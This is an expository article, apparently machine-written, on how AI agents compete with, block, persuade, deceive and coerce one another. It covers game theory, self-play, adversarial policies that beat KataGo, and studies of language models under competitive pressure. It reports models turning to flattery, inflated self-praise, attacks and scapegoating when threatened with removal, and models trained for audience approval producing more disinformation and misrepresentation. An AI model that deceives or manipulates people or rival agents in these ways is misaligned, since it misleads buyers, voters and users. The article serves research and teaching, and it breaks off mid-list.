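# Competition, Blocking, Persuasion and Coercion Between AI Agents

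## Social action and the two meanings of "non-cooperative"

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, with some freedom over how to reach it. AI agents often share an environment, such as a marketplace, a road network or a video game, so one agent's actions affect what the others can achieve. An agent that can predict these effects may start to act on the other agents as well as on the world. It may help them, compete with them for the same thing, block them, persuade or deceive them, or threaten them. Research on these interactions draws mostly on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, and on older work in computer science on systems of many agents. Cooperative AI, a newer field named in 2020, overlaps with both and studies how AI can help humans and machines improve their joint welfare.

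Suppose two shopping agents, A and B, are trying to buy the same camera for different buyers, and the shop has only one left. A can outbid B, which makes B's lower bid worthless. It can reserve the camera, so that B can't bid at all. It can argue to B that a newer model would suit B's buyer better, or falsely claim that the last camera is defective. It can threaten to bid against B on every other item on B's list unless B drops out. And if the two agents meet every week and B adjusts its bidding based on what worked before, A can bid in a way that trains B to stop bidding on cameras.

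In this case, one agent changes what another does by five routes. Competition works through what the other agent can gain, blocking through what it can do, persuasion and deception through what it believes, and coercion through threatened penalties. The weekly training of B works through how B learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. These routes mix in practice. For example, A's threat has no effect unless B believes it.

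Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, mentions an early case of a shopping agent being blocked. A number of CD stores banned BargainFinder because its aims did not clearly benefit any particular store. d'Inverno and Luck, in *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, list three options for an agent that needs something another agent already holds. The agent can persuade the holder to share or release it, take it without permission, or find a substitute. The list omits threatening the holder, which is an obvious fourth option.

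### Interference and dependence

Much of the vocabulary for describing interactions between A and B comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), he tried to explain social life by starting from individual agents, each with its own beliefs and goals, acting in a common world. A belief here is what the agent represents as true, and a goal is a represented state of the world that guides its actions. Neither term implies consciousness.

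The analysis of social action starts with interference, which is the effect of one agent's action on another's goals, whether helpful or harmful, intended or not. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) gives two examples. Joe sinks every basketball shot when he plays alone but misses more when Ray defends the basket. Ray cannot lift a couch by himself but can with Joe's help. Agents can interfere with each other without being in contact or knowing about each other. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis point out in *Beyond Goal-Rationality* that systems pursuing their own goals in a shared environment can affect one another indirectly and in ways nobody anticipated. For example, if A buys the last camera, B, who also wants one, fails to get it, even if A has no record that B exists.

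Next comes dependence, for which Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, give a semi-formal definition. Write $\mathrm{Pow}(i,\tau,c,t)$ for the statement that agent $i$ has the ability and resources to carry out task $\tau$ (an action paired with the goal it serves) in context $c$ at time $t$, and $\mathrm{LoPow}$ for the lack of that power. Then agent $i$ objectively depends on agent $j$ when

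$$\mathrm{LoPow}(i,\tau,c,t) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{Pow}(j,\tau,c,t).$$

Power in this sense means a high probability of success, above some threshold, but not a guarantee. The dependence is "objective" because it holds whatever the two agents believe about it.

In the reservation example, B can buy the camera without A until A reserves it. After that, B needs A to release it. A's harmful interference has made B dependent on A, and A can now charge for the release. B's subjective dependence, which is what B believes about its own dependence, determines how much A can charge. If another shop has the same camera in stock and B doesn't know, B may pay A for a release it doesn't need. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that believed dependence determines negotiating power and that the belief can be wrong, which explains why an agent would try to influence another's beliefs.

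Dependence can also run both ways. In reciprocal dependence, two agents need each other for different goals, as a shop and a buyer do. In mutual dependence, they need each other for the same goal, like two people carrying a couch. Castelfranchi (1998) argues in *Through the Minds of the Agents* that in an exchange, a rational agent that pursues only its own goal should try to take the other's help and give nothing back. Under mutual dependence, cheating this way would defeat the agent's own goal. In *Healing Social Sciences' Psycho-phobia*, Castelfranchi (2015) restates the distinction and reserves "cooperation" in its strict sense for the mutual case. This is narrower than the usage in cooperative AI, where any action toward joint welfare counts, including a fair trade.

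At the outset, A and B need nothing from each other. They have what Conte calls concurrent goals, meaning that each wants the same resource for itself. But she adds that everyone in a market can stay in it only if others still see them as a possible partner. An agent that lies about defective cameras risks that status, and BargainFinder lost it with the stores that blocked it.

### Adapting to another agent, and changing it

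Agents that interfere with each other have reason to coordinate, and in this literature the word carries no promise of friendliness. Omicini, Ricci and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (a paper with Castelfranchi among its co-authors), define coordination as the part of an agent's activity that copes with interference, whether the interference is an opportunity or an obstacle. Castelfranchi's 1997 account sorts it along three lines:

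- **Reactive or anticipatory.** B coordinates reactively if it sees the camera disappear and then tries another shop. It coordinates in anticipation if it expects A's reservation and gets in first. *Obligations and Cooperation* ties the anticipatory kind to an ability to predict what other agents will do.
- **Unilateral or bilateral.** Either one agent adapts to the other, or each adapts to the other.
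- **Selfish or collaborative.** An agent may adapt for the sake of its own goal only, or in order to make room for the other's goal too.

Omicini and colleagues refine the second line according to what each agent knows. At the lowest level, X watches Y and adapts while Y is unaware of it. At the next, Y knows that X is watching. Above that, both watch and each knows that the other is watching. At the highest level, each also knows that the other intends to coordinate. The higher levels matter for rivals because an agent that knows it is being watched can act to help the observer or to mislead it.

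In all of these cases an agent adjusts itself, but an agent can also influence others. Castelfranchi (2011) argues in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* that social life includes changing what others do, and that for agents with beliefs and goals this means changing their minds first. Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, go further and treat influence as central to all interaction between agents. They include cases in which one agent adopts another's goal without the other being aware of any interaction.

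Unilateral coordination differs from unilateral influence in which agent changes its behaviour. If A watches B's bids and times its own in response, A has coordinated unilaterally by changing its own behaviour. If A sends the false message about a defect and B goes elsewhere without trying to steer A, A has unilaterally influenced B's behaviour. Influence is bilateral when each agent acts to change the other's behaviour, for example when A threatens B and B threatens A in return.

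Castelfranchi's best-known distinction, between weak and strong social action, is independent of these. Social action takes account of other agents as agents with beliefs and goals of their own. It is weak when it rests on beliefs about the other's mind, and strong when it also rests on a goal about the other's mind or actions. Suppose A predicts that B's budget ends at 80, and bids 81. This is weak social action, because A uses a belief about B but would do just as well if B were absent. If A instead opens at 95 so that B will judge the contest hopeless and leave, the action is strong, because B's departure is now one of A's goals. The two can't always be told apart from the bid alone, since A could also open at 95 out of caution. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008), in *Cambiare la mente*, suspect that strong social action is the norm, at least among people, and that we read minds mainly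 because we need to change them.

From here Castelfranchi argues that cooperation and competition have the same foundation. Both are group-level patterns, and he holds that single actions can be connected to them only through the social character of each action, meaning what each agent believes about the others and wants of them. In his analysis of help, X adopts Y's goal when X comes to have the goal *because* X believes that Y has it. X's motive may be anything from affection to profit, as when people feed chickens in order to eat them. Rivalry works the same way, except that A comes to want B *not* to get the camera because A believes that B wants it. A helpful agent would need the same beliefs about B. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) reaches a similar view by considering how to measure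 social intelligence. It defines competitive and cooperative social intelligence with one formula, the capability to perform best among other agents, and varies only whether those agents compete for the same rewards or share them.

The argument is too strong as a claim about all competition. Two simple scripts that never represent each other can still race for the last camera, and one of them will lose. This is harmful interference between agents whose goals clash, and most people would call it competition, but it involves no social action, weak or strong. Castelfranchi half concedes this, since the 1997 paper also says that structures which exist before anybody thinks about them need modelling, and that some cooperation emerges unplanned. A narrower version is defensible, in which unaware agents can compete but an agent needs a representation of its target's mind to persuade, deceive or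 threaten it on purpose.

Whether a given artificial agent has such representations is a separate question. In 1998 Castelfranchi classed simple neural-network agents as "sub-cognitive", meaning that no explicit internal goal or belief regulates what they do. An agent built on a large trained network may or may not be sub-cognitive in this sense. Observing it outbid or mislead a rival doesn't settle the question, because training can produce that behaviour with or without the corresponding goal.

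### Players, actions and payoffs

Game theory describes the situation agents are in and leaves out their internal workings. A game has players $i = 1, \dots, n$. Each player $i$ picks an action $x_i$ from a set $X_i$. A payoff function $u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$ gives the value of the result to player $i$, where $x_{-i}$ denotes the other players' actions.

Say the camera is worth 100 to each buyer. A and B each submit one sealed bid, of 60 or 70. The higher bid wins and the winner pays what it bid; a coin toss settles ties. If both bid 60, each has an even chance of a gain of 40, so each payoff is 20. The full table, with A's payoff first:

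| | B bids 60 | B bids 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids 60** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **A bids 70** | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other, given the other players' choices. A's best response is to bid 70 whether the other player bids 60 (for a payoff of 30 instead of 20) or 70 (15 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both players to bid 70, even though both would be better off if they both bid 60.

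Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. Games of common interest are at one extreme, with $u_1 = u_2$ in every outcome. Zero-sum games are at the other, with $u_1 + u_2 = 0$, so whatever one player gains the other loses. If the shop fixed the price at 60 and the agents only raced for the unit, the winner would get 40 and the loser nothing. Subtracting 20 from every payoff makes this race zero-sum without changing any best response. The bidding game is between the extremes and has mixed motives, because A and B disagree about who should win but both prefer low bids.

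Where a situation falls on this range depends on who counts as a player. If we count the shop as a player in the bidding game, with the sale price as its payoff, the three payoffs sum to 100 in every cell. The shop loses what A and B save by bidding low. This illustrates Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's general point that a zero-sum game with three or more players can contain cooperation, because two of them can join forces against a third.

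It also depends on what the players want. Payoffs need not be selfish, and Castelfranchi complains that economists and game theorists agree with this in principle and then forget it. Rationality, he argues, is an empty shell that picks the best move for given goals, and those goals may include somebody else's good. The table bears him out. Let each agent value the other's gain as much as its own, so that both now receive the sum of the two numbers in each cell: 40 if both bid 60, and 30 otherwise. The best response to 60 is now 60, and two low bids form an equilibrium. (Two high bids remain one as well, since neither agent can improve on 30 by moving alone.)

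A table this simple can represent only some of the five routes. It already includes competition, because B's bid changes what A's bids are worth. Blocking removes an action from $X_i$. To represent persuasion and deception, the model needs a fact that one player is unsure of, such as whether the camera works, and probabilities that a message can change. A threat needs moves in sequence, so that one player can announce what it will do *if* the other bids. Influence on learning needs repeated rounds and a rule for how past results change the next choice.

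### What "non-cooperative" means

In ordinary speech, non-cooperative agents are agents that do not seek a joint benefit. In game theory, "non-cooperative" describes the players' situation, not their attitudes. A game is non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. No court, escrow account or software will enforce a promise, so a player can be expected to keep one only if doing so is in its interest at the time.

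The bidding game is non-cooperative in this technical sense. A and B can promise each other to bid 60, and each then does better by breaking the promise. Now let them sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who bids 70 forfeits 20 to the marketplace. A bid of 70 then yields 10 against a low bid and −5 against a high one, while a bid of 60 still yields 20 and 0, so both bid low. The agents' goals are as selfish as before. Only the enforcement has changed. (The contract is also a bidding ring, which competition law generally forbids, and the shop would have a view on how cooperative it is.)

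In other cases, only one of the two meanings applies. Suppose two shopping agents work for the same buyer. The last camera is in one of two shops, each agent has time to search one, and the agents can't communicate or make a binding agreement. The buyer is sure to get the camera only if they search different shops. The agents have identical interests and each is trying to help the other succeed, but in game theory they are still playing a non-cooperative game. The game has two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the shops, and because the agents have no way to settle on one, they may well search the same shop.

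This case also limits another of Castelfranchi's complaints. He objects that game theory treats cooperation as a move between opponents that is by definition less convenient than the alternatives. That is true of the bidding game, where bidding 60 leaves an agent 10 worse off if the other does the same and 15 worse off if the other doesn't. In the search for the camera, though, an agent loses nothing by going to the shop that the other has left free. His objection is fair when applied to the habit of taking dilemmas as the model of all cooperation, but game theory has always been able to represent cooperation that requires no sacrifice.

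For the reverse case, suppose a marketplace offers a rebate of 90 to three rival agents, A, B and C, to be split however any two of them agree by enforceable contract. Game theorists would class this as a cooperative game because the agents can make binding agreements. Yet each agent wants as much of the fixed sum as it can get, and the contract serves to cut one of them out. If A and B are about to sign for 45 each, C can offer B 50 and keep 40, and A can then offer C 45. Whatever split is proposed, two of the agents can both get more by signing a different deal.

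## Competition for the same goal

When two agents want the same thing and only one can have it, each can try to outdo or block the other. Game theory's clearest results on this kind of conflict are for two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose B wants to shop without meeting A, while A profits from turning up where B does, because it can then outbid B. There are two shops. A gains 2 if they meet at shop 1 and 1 if they meet at shop 2, and it loses 1 if they miss each other. B's payoffs are A's with the sign reversed, so a table of A's payoffs describes the whole game:

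| | B goes to shop 1 | B goes to shop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to shop 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **A goes to shop 2** | −1 | 1 |

If A always goes to one shop, B will go to the other, so A has to randomise. Let $p$ be the probability that A goes to shop 1. A then averages $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ if B goes to shop 1, and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ if B goes to shop 2. Raising $p$ increases the first average and lowers the second, so A's worst-case average is highest where the two are equal. That happens at $p=0.4$, where A averages 0.2 whatever B does. By the same calculation, B can hold A to an average of 0.2, whatever A does, by going to shop 1 with probability 0.4.

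The two numbers had to match. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most that one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it. If $M$ is the table of A's payoffs and $p$ and $q$ are now the two players' lists of probabilities, this minimax theorem states that

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\; p^{\top}Mq \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p}\; p^{\top}Mq \;=\; v,$$

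where $v$ is the value of the game, here 0.2. A doesn't need to know anything about B to secure this. It could even announce its probabilities in advance, as long as it kept each day's choice secret.

The safe strategy doesn't take advantage of B's mistakes. If B went to shop 1 every day, A could collect 2 each time by going there too, but would still average only 0.2 if it kept to $p=0.4$. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to collect more from weak opponents than equilibrium play would. Its training opponents include hand-written players with typical human flaws, such as being too aggressive or too cautious.

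### Where the guarantee fails

When a third agent, C, joins, each of the three picks a shop, and an agent that ends up alone collects 1 from each of the others. If all three meet, nobody pays. When every agent tosses a fair coin, each averages 0 and none can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If B always goes to shop 1 and C always goes to shop 2, A meets one of them and pays 1 whatever it does. If A keeps tossing its coin, B and C average 0.5 each and neither would gain by moving, so this is also an equilibrium, although B and C need not have agreed on anything. A plays the same coin toss in both equilibria but averages 0 in the first and −1 in the second. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo observe that cooperation matters more as the number of players grows.

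With mixed motives, B may have no reason to do as much harm as it can, in which case preparing for the most harmful possible B is too cautious. This is clearest when interests coincide completely, as with the two agents that search two shops for the same buyer. If one agent picks its shop at random, the buyer has at least a 75% chance of getting the camera, whatever the other agent does. If the agents search different shops, the chance is 100%.

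### Competition that wastes the prize

So far winning has cost nothing. In practice, competitors spend money, time or computing power on trying to win, and the loser doesn't get it back. Economists model this as a contest. In the standard version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the total effort. A player's payoff, as *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) sets it out, is this chance times the value of winning, minus the effort. For a prize of 100, with A spending $x$ and B spending $y$, A's average payoff is

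$$u_A = 100\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x .$$

A should increase its effort as long as one more unit adds more than 1 to its expected winnings, and should stop where $100y/(x+y)^2 = 1$. The same condition holds for B with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and both conditions hold when $x=y=25$. Each agent then wins half the time and keeps $50-25=25$ on average. If both had spent the same tiny amount, each would still have won half the time and kept nearly 50. But this restraint is unstable, because if both spend 1, A can raise its effort to 9, win 90% of the time and average 81 instead of 49.

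Economists call the share of a prize that competitors spend competing for it "rent dissipation". *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest this share does not depend on the size of the prize. In equilibrium, two players together spend half the prize whatever its size, so they would spend 250 each competing for 1,000. The share rises with the number of competitors. Ten players competing for 100 would spend 9 each, or 90 in total, leaving each an average gain of 1.

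Total spending also depends on whether the contest comes in stages. Let A and B compete for the same prize of 100 in a best-of-three series, where each round works like the contest above. A player's stake in a round is the difference between its prospects after winning and after losing that round. If the series is tied at one win each, the last round is simply the contest for 100, so each player spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. In the second round, the leader therefore has 75 at stake (100 instead of 25), and the player behind has 25 (25 instead of 0). In equilibrium, they spend about 14 and 5. In the opening round, they spend about 16 each because winning it brings a large advantage. The players together spend 64 on average over the series, compared with 50 in a single round.

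All this assumes that each agent cares about its own score. Now let each maximise its lead, meaning its own payoff minus its rival's. A's objective becomes

$$u_A-u_B = 100\,\frac{x-y}{x+y} - x + y ,$$

and in equilibrium each spends 50 and keeps nothing. Against a rival that spends 25, raising effort from 25 to 50 cuts an agent's own average from 25 to about 17. But it cuts the rival's from 25 to about 8, so the agent pulls ahead. srconstantin (2019), in *Is Stupidity Strength?*, describes overinvestment of this kind among animals as a possible spite strategy, one that harms the individual but harms its opponent more.

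Evolution can favour spite because a strategy can spread even when it does badly, as long as its rivals do worse. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) showed that evolutionarily stable behaviour in these contests differs from Nash equilibrium, and that total effort may exceed the value of the prize. Suppose the chance of winning depends on effort raised to the power 1.5, which gives the bigger spender a larger advantage. Two agents that maximise their lead then spend 75 each on a prize of 100. Both lose 25 on average, but neither would quit, because a quitter would get 0 while its rival made 25, putting the quitter behind. Leininger argues in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that total effort in a Nash equilibrium without randomisation is always less than the value of the prize when the number of players is finite.

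In a zero-sum game, maximizing an agent's own score is the same objective as maximizing its lead over its opponent, since one rises exactly when the other does. The two objectives differ once competing itself lowers scores. A developer who keeps whichever agent wins the most head-to-head matches is selecting for the lead, even if a high score would serve users better.

### How agents learn to compete

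Few interesting games are small enough to solve by hand, but an agent can learn to play them through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. It starts with roughly random moves and, over many games, becomes more likely to make the moves that led to wins. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the two stay evenly matched, and the agent needs no human games to learn from. In practice, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one side often keeps its strategy (its "policy") fixed while the other adapts, and then they swap.

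The weakness of this method is that an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent without getting better overall. For example, a strategy game might have three plans, where early attack beats all-out growth, all-out growth beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats early attack. An agent that starts with early attacks will learn to defend, then to grow, then to attack early again. Each version beats the one before it, so a chart of wins against the previous version shows steady progress even though the agent is repeating the same three plans. It may also forget how to beat earlier versions. The same problem occurs in the shop game, which has only two actions. A learns to go to shop 1, B learns to avoid it, A follows B to shop 2, and B returns to shop 1.

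Fictitious play addresses the problem by giving agents a longer memory. Each agent counts how often its opponent has used each action and plays the best response to those frequencies instead of the last move. The agents may still switch back and forth, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies approach an equilibrium. In the shop game, each agent's share of visits to shop 1 tends to 0.4.

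In larger games, the agent trains against a sample of its own past versions instead of a table of counts. Many of these versions are too weak for it to learn from, so prioritised fictitious self-play samples the harder opponents more often. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) discusses Digital Red Queen, a recent example in which language models write and evolve small programs that compete to survive inside a virtual machine. Each new program has to face all the earlier champions.

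A further step is to grow a population of strategies deliberately. The best-known method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four operations:

1. Play every strategy in the population against every other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve this table as an ordinary game, which gives a probability for each strategy.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the population and start again.

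If the population contains only the early attack, the method adds heavy defence, which beats it, and then growth, which beats heavy defence. The early attack beats growth, so the three plans form a cycle. If each wins by the same margin, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no mix of the three can beat that on average. League training, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, also keeps a population and includes members trained to find weaknesses in the others.

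To test whether such methods work, researchers can freeze the trained agent and train a new one, an "exploiter", solely to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in a two-player game and used the exploiter's success rate to measure how exploitable the frozen agent was. A policy trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all of the policies from two-player training, which included league training and PSRO. The test can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, because a better exploiter might succeed where another failed.

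Populations also have limits. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that with a finite computing budget, each new strategy gets only part of the training it needs, so the population fills with partly trained members and enlarging it brings diminishing returns.

### From backgammon to Stratego

Programs have learned games through self-play since at least the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way. AlphaGo combined self-play with search to beat the strongest human Go players in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that learning from scratch was faster than starting from the games of human grandmasters. In poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, Libratus beat champion players in 2017. It made unusually large bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), were not part of top-level play at the time.

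Hidden information makes learning harder because the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces. If a player makes a large bet only with a strong hand, the bet reveals that the hand is strong. To bluff well, the player must make the same bet with the right proportion of weak hands. The most successful poker programs tracked every hand a player might hold, which is feasible for the 1,326 starting hands of Texas hold'em. Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges 40 concealed pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, too many to track this way. An expensive industrial project published in 2022 failed to surpass the best human Stratego players.

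*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that achieved this. One network proposes moves and predicts the outcome, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements from the second network, plays out candidate moves under each and shifts its choice toward the ones that do best. Self-play tends to cycle or become chaotic in games of hidden information, so the main innovation was to add a penalty during training that discourages extreme strategies, and to keep the size of each learning step in proportion to that penalty. Both start large to allow fast progress, then shrink so that the penalty doesn't distort the final strategy.

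Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and knew the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Programs built with the same techniques also beat three top players at Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side. The techniques are not specific to competition, since they also set a record at Hanabi, a card game in which all players are on the same team.

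Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for Generals.io, a real-time war game in which players see only part of the map. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, and its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public ladder.

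These matches show that the programs are stronger than the best human players, but not how close the programs are to a minimax strategy, which would be safe against every opponent, including those they haven't yet faced.

### Beating a strong agent without playing well

A Go program can play at a superhuman level and still lose consistently to an agent trained to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The agents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateur human players can easily beat these agents. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form another circle.

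An adversarial policy is a strategy designed to make one particular opponent play badly. The attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves. It can also feed positions to the victim's network to predict the reply, but it has no access to the numbers inside the network. The most reliable attack in Go exploits groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo misjudges whether such a ring is in danger, does nothing to save it and loses the whole group. People can learn to use this attack, and a novice can learn to defend against it.

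*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-made examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training games, which KataGo's developer had already begun to do. The second ran nine rounds in which an attacker was trained to find a new exploit and the defender was then trained to stop it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. In the table, "visits" measures how much a program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

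| Defence | Against the original attacker | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made ring positions | Never lost | Lost 92% of games; the extra attack training took 8% of the compute used for the defence |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games at most | Lost 81% at 512 visits, to an attacker with under 5% of its compute |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

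The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% once the defender searched eight times as much. But another attacker won 42% even against a defender using 65,536 visits. Most of the new attacks were again variants of the ring that look nearly the same as the original to a human. One was a new kind of attack that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing.

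Since changing the architecture didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An agent that only ever plays its equal may never see the odd positions in which its judgment fails. This fits a remark in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that self-play searches for the most robust strategies, not for every way of beating a given opponent. Population methods such as PSRO might find the ring attack and train it away, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying them. They also found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

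An attacker does not have to be the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to neutral agents in settings with several parties, including StarCraft II maps. Retraining the victims against three known attackers did not defend them well.

### Language models under competitive pressure

Go programs compete because training has shaped them to win, but a few lines of text can put a language model into competition. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models discuss a task over several rounds, with each model seeing all the earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt told every model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner, that completing the task came first, and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". They used a small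 group of four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) and a large group that added six more.

The three tasks were BrowseComp-Plus, which has research questions with a correct answer, Researchy Questions, which calls for a research proposal, and Persuasion, which calls for a short argumentative essay. Another language model rated each agent's contributions for flattery, inflammatory tone, inflated claims about the agent itself and attacks on the other agents. The "over-competition" score is the average of these four ratings. Each cell below gives this score, then the quality of the answers, which is accuracy for BrowseComp-Plus and factuality for the other two tasks.

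| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 models | Competitive, 4 models | Competitive with fair judge, 4 models | Competitive, 10 models | Competitive with fair judge, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Researchy Questions | 0.25 / 0.28 | 1.15 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 0.27 / 0.50 | 1.18 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.36 | 0.92 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.40 |

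The competitive prompt raised the over-competition score on every task, and by far the most on tasks with no correct answer. Most of the rise came from inflated self-praise, along with inflammatory language and attacks on the other models. Factuality fell by about half or more on the two open-ended tasks. On Persuasion, discussions drifted off topic in 81% of cases, up from 15%, although on Researchy Questions they drifted slightly less than before.

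Adding a "fair judge", a separate model that commented on each proposal's merits after every round, roughly halved the over-competition score in most settings. It also halved accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, the only task with clear right and wrong answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The judge was also not given the correct answer, so it may have steered the group toward plausible mistakes. A biased judge, which praised one favourite regardless of quality, led to more flattery. Over-competition also fell when the models judged each other and voted on the worst proposal, but they began to compete over the votes. On the Persuasion task, the rating for scapegoating (running down a rival to save oneself) rose from 0.08 in the first round of voting to 0.42 in the third.

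A group of ten models competed a little less fiercely than a group of four. This is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the six added models differed from the original four and some were calmer to begin with. A larger limitation is that the prompt introduced a single winner and the threat of removal together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rivalry and threat. It also measures how models respond to being *told* that they are in a fight, and that response may depend heavily on how people write about such fights.

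El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead studied competition through training. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item, and twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for untruths and other harms.

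In sales, Llama trained with text feedback did 5.9 percentage points better than an even split against its untrained version, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In elections, it gained 4.9 points while disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The sharpest rise in disinformation came from Qwen on social media, where it went from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts as the model gained 7.5 points. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

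The paper's summary makes the trade of truth for success look more consistent than it is, because for sales and elections it pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. Some individual results don't fit that pattern. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, and Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful with almost no gain in sales. The Qwen result raises the possibility that fine-tuning itself causes some of the harm. The paper compares the trained models with untrained ones, and adding a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help show whether it does.

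El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. They again found competitive gains, along with rises in misrepresentation (18% on average, relative to the starting level) and populist rhetoric (19%). Disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the persuasive gain, at least, was not limited to simulated customers.

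The set-up also makes lying unusually safe. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so they could not detect an invented feature. Real buyers can return the watch case, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish fabrication. One of the two pitches must win here, and a false claim harms the buyer, whereas the competitors in the contest for a prize of 100 paid for the waste themselves.

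## Blocking another agent's options

Blocking means acting so that another agent can no longer reach its goal, as A does when it reserves the last camera. Agents that want the same thing have a reason to block each other, but a blocker doesn't have to want the thing itself. For example, police officers who close a station to stop a fugitive don't want to take the train themselves. If the blocker cares only about stopping the other agent, the game is still zero-sum, because one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

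### Counterplanning

To block another agent's goal, an agent has to work out what the goal is and what it depends on. The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell named this task counterplanning in 1981, as *Counterplanning in Real-Time Strategy Games through Goal Recognition* notes. *Counterplanning Using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco et al., 2018) automated it with tools from AI planning, which represents the world as a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires and changes. The method works on any problem in this form, so the same program can try to stop a fugitive or a rival recruiter.

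The blocker knows what actions the seeker can take and has a list of goals the seeker may have, but doesn't know which is the real one. Each agent takes one action per time step and sees what the other does. The blocker then goes through four operations:

1. Compare the seeker's actions so far with efficient plans for each goal on the list, and keep the goals that fit best.
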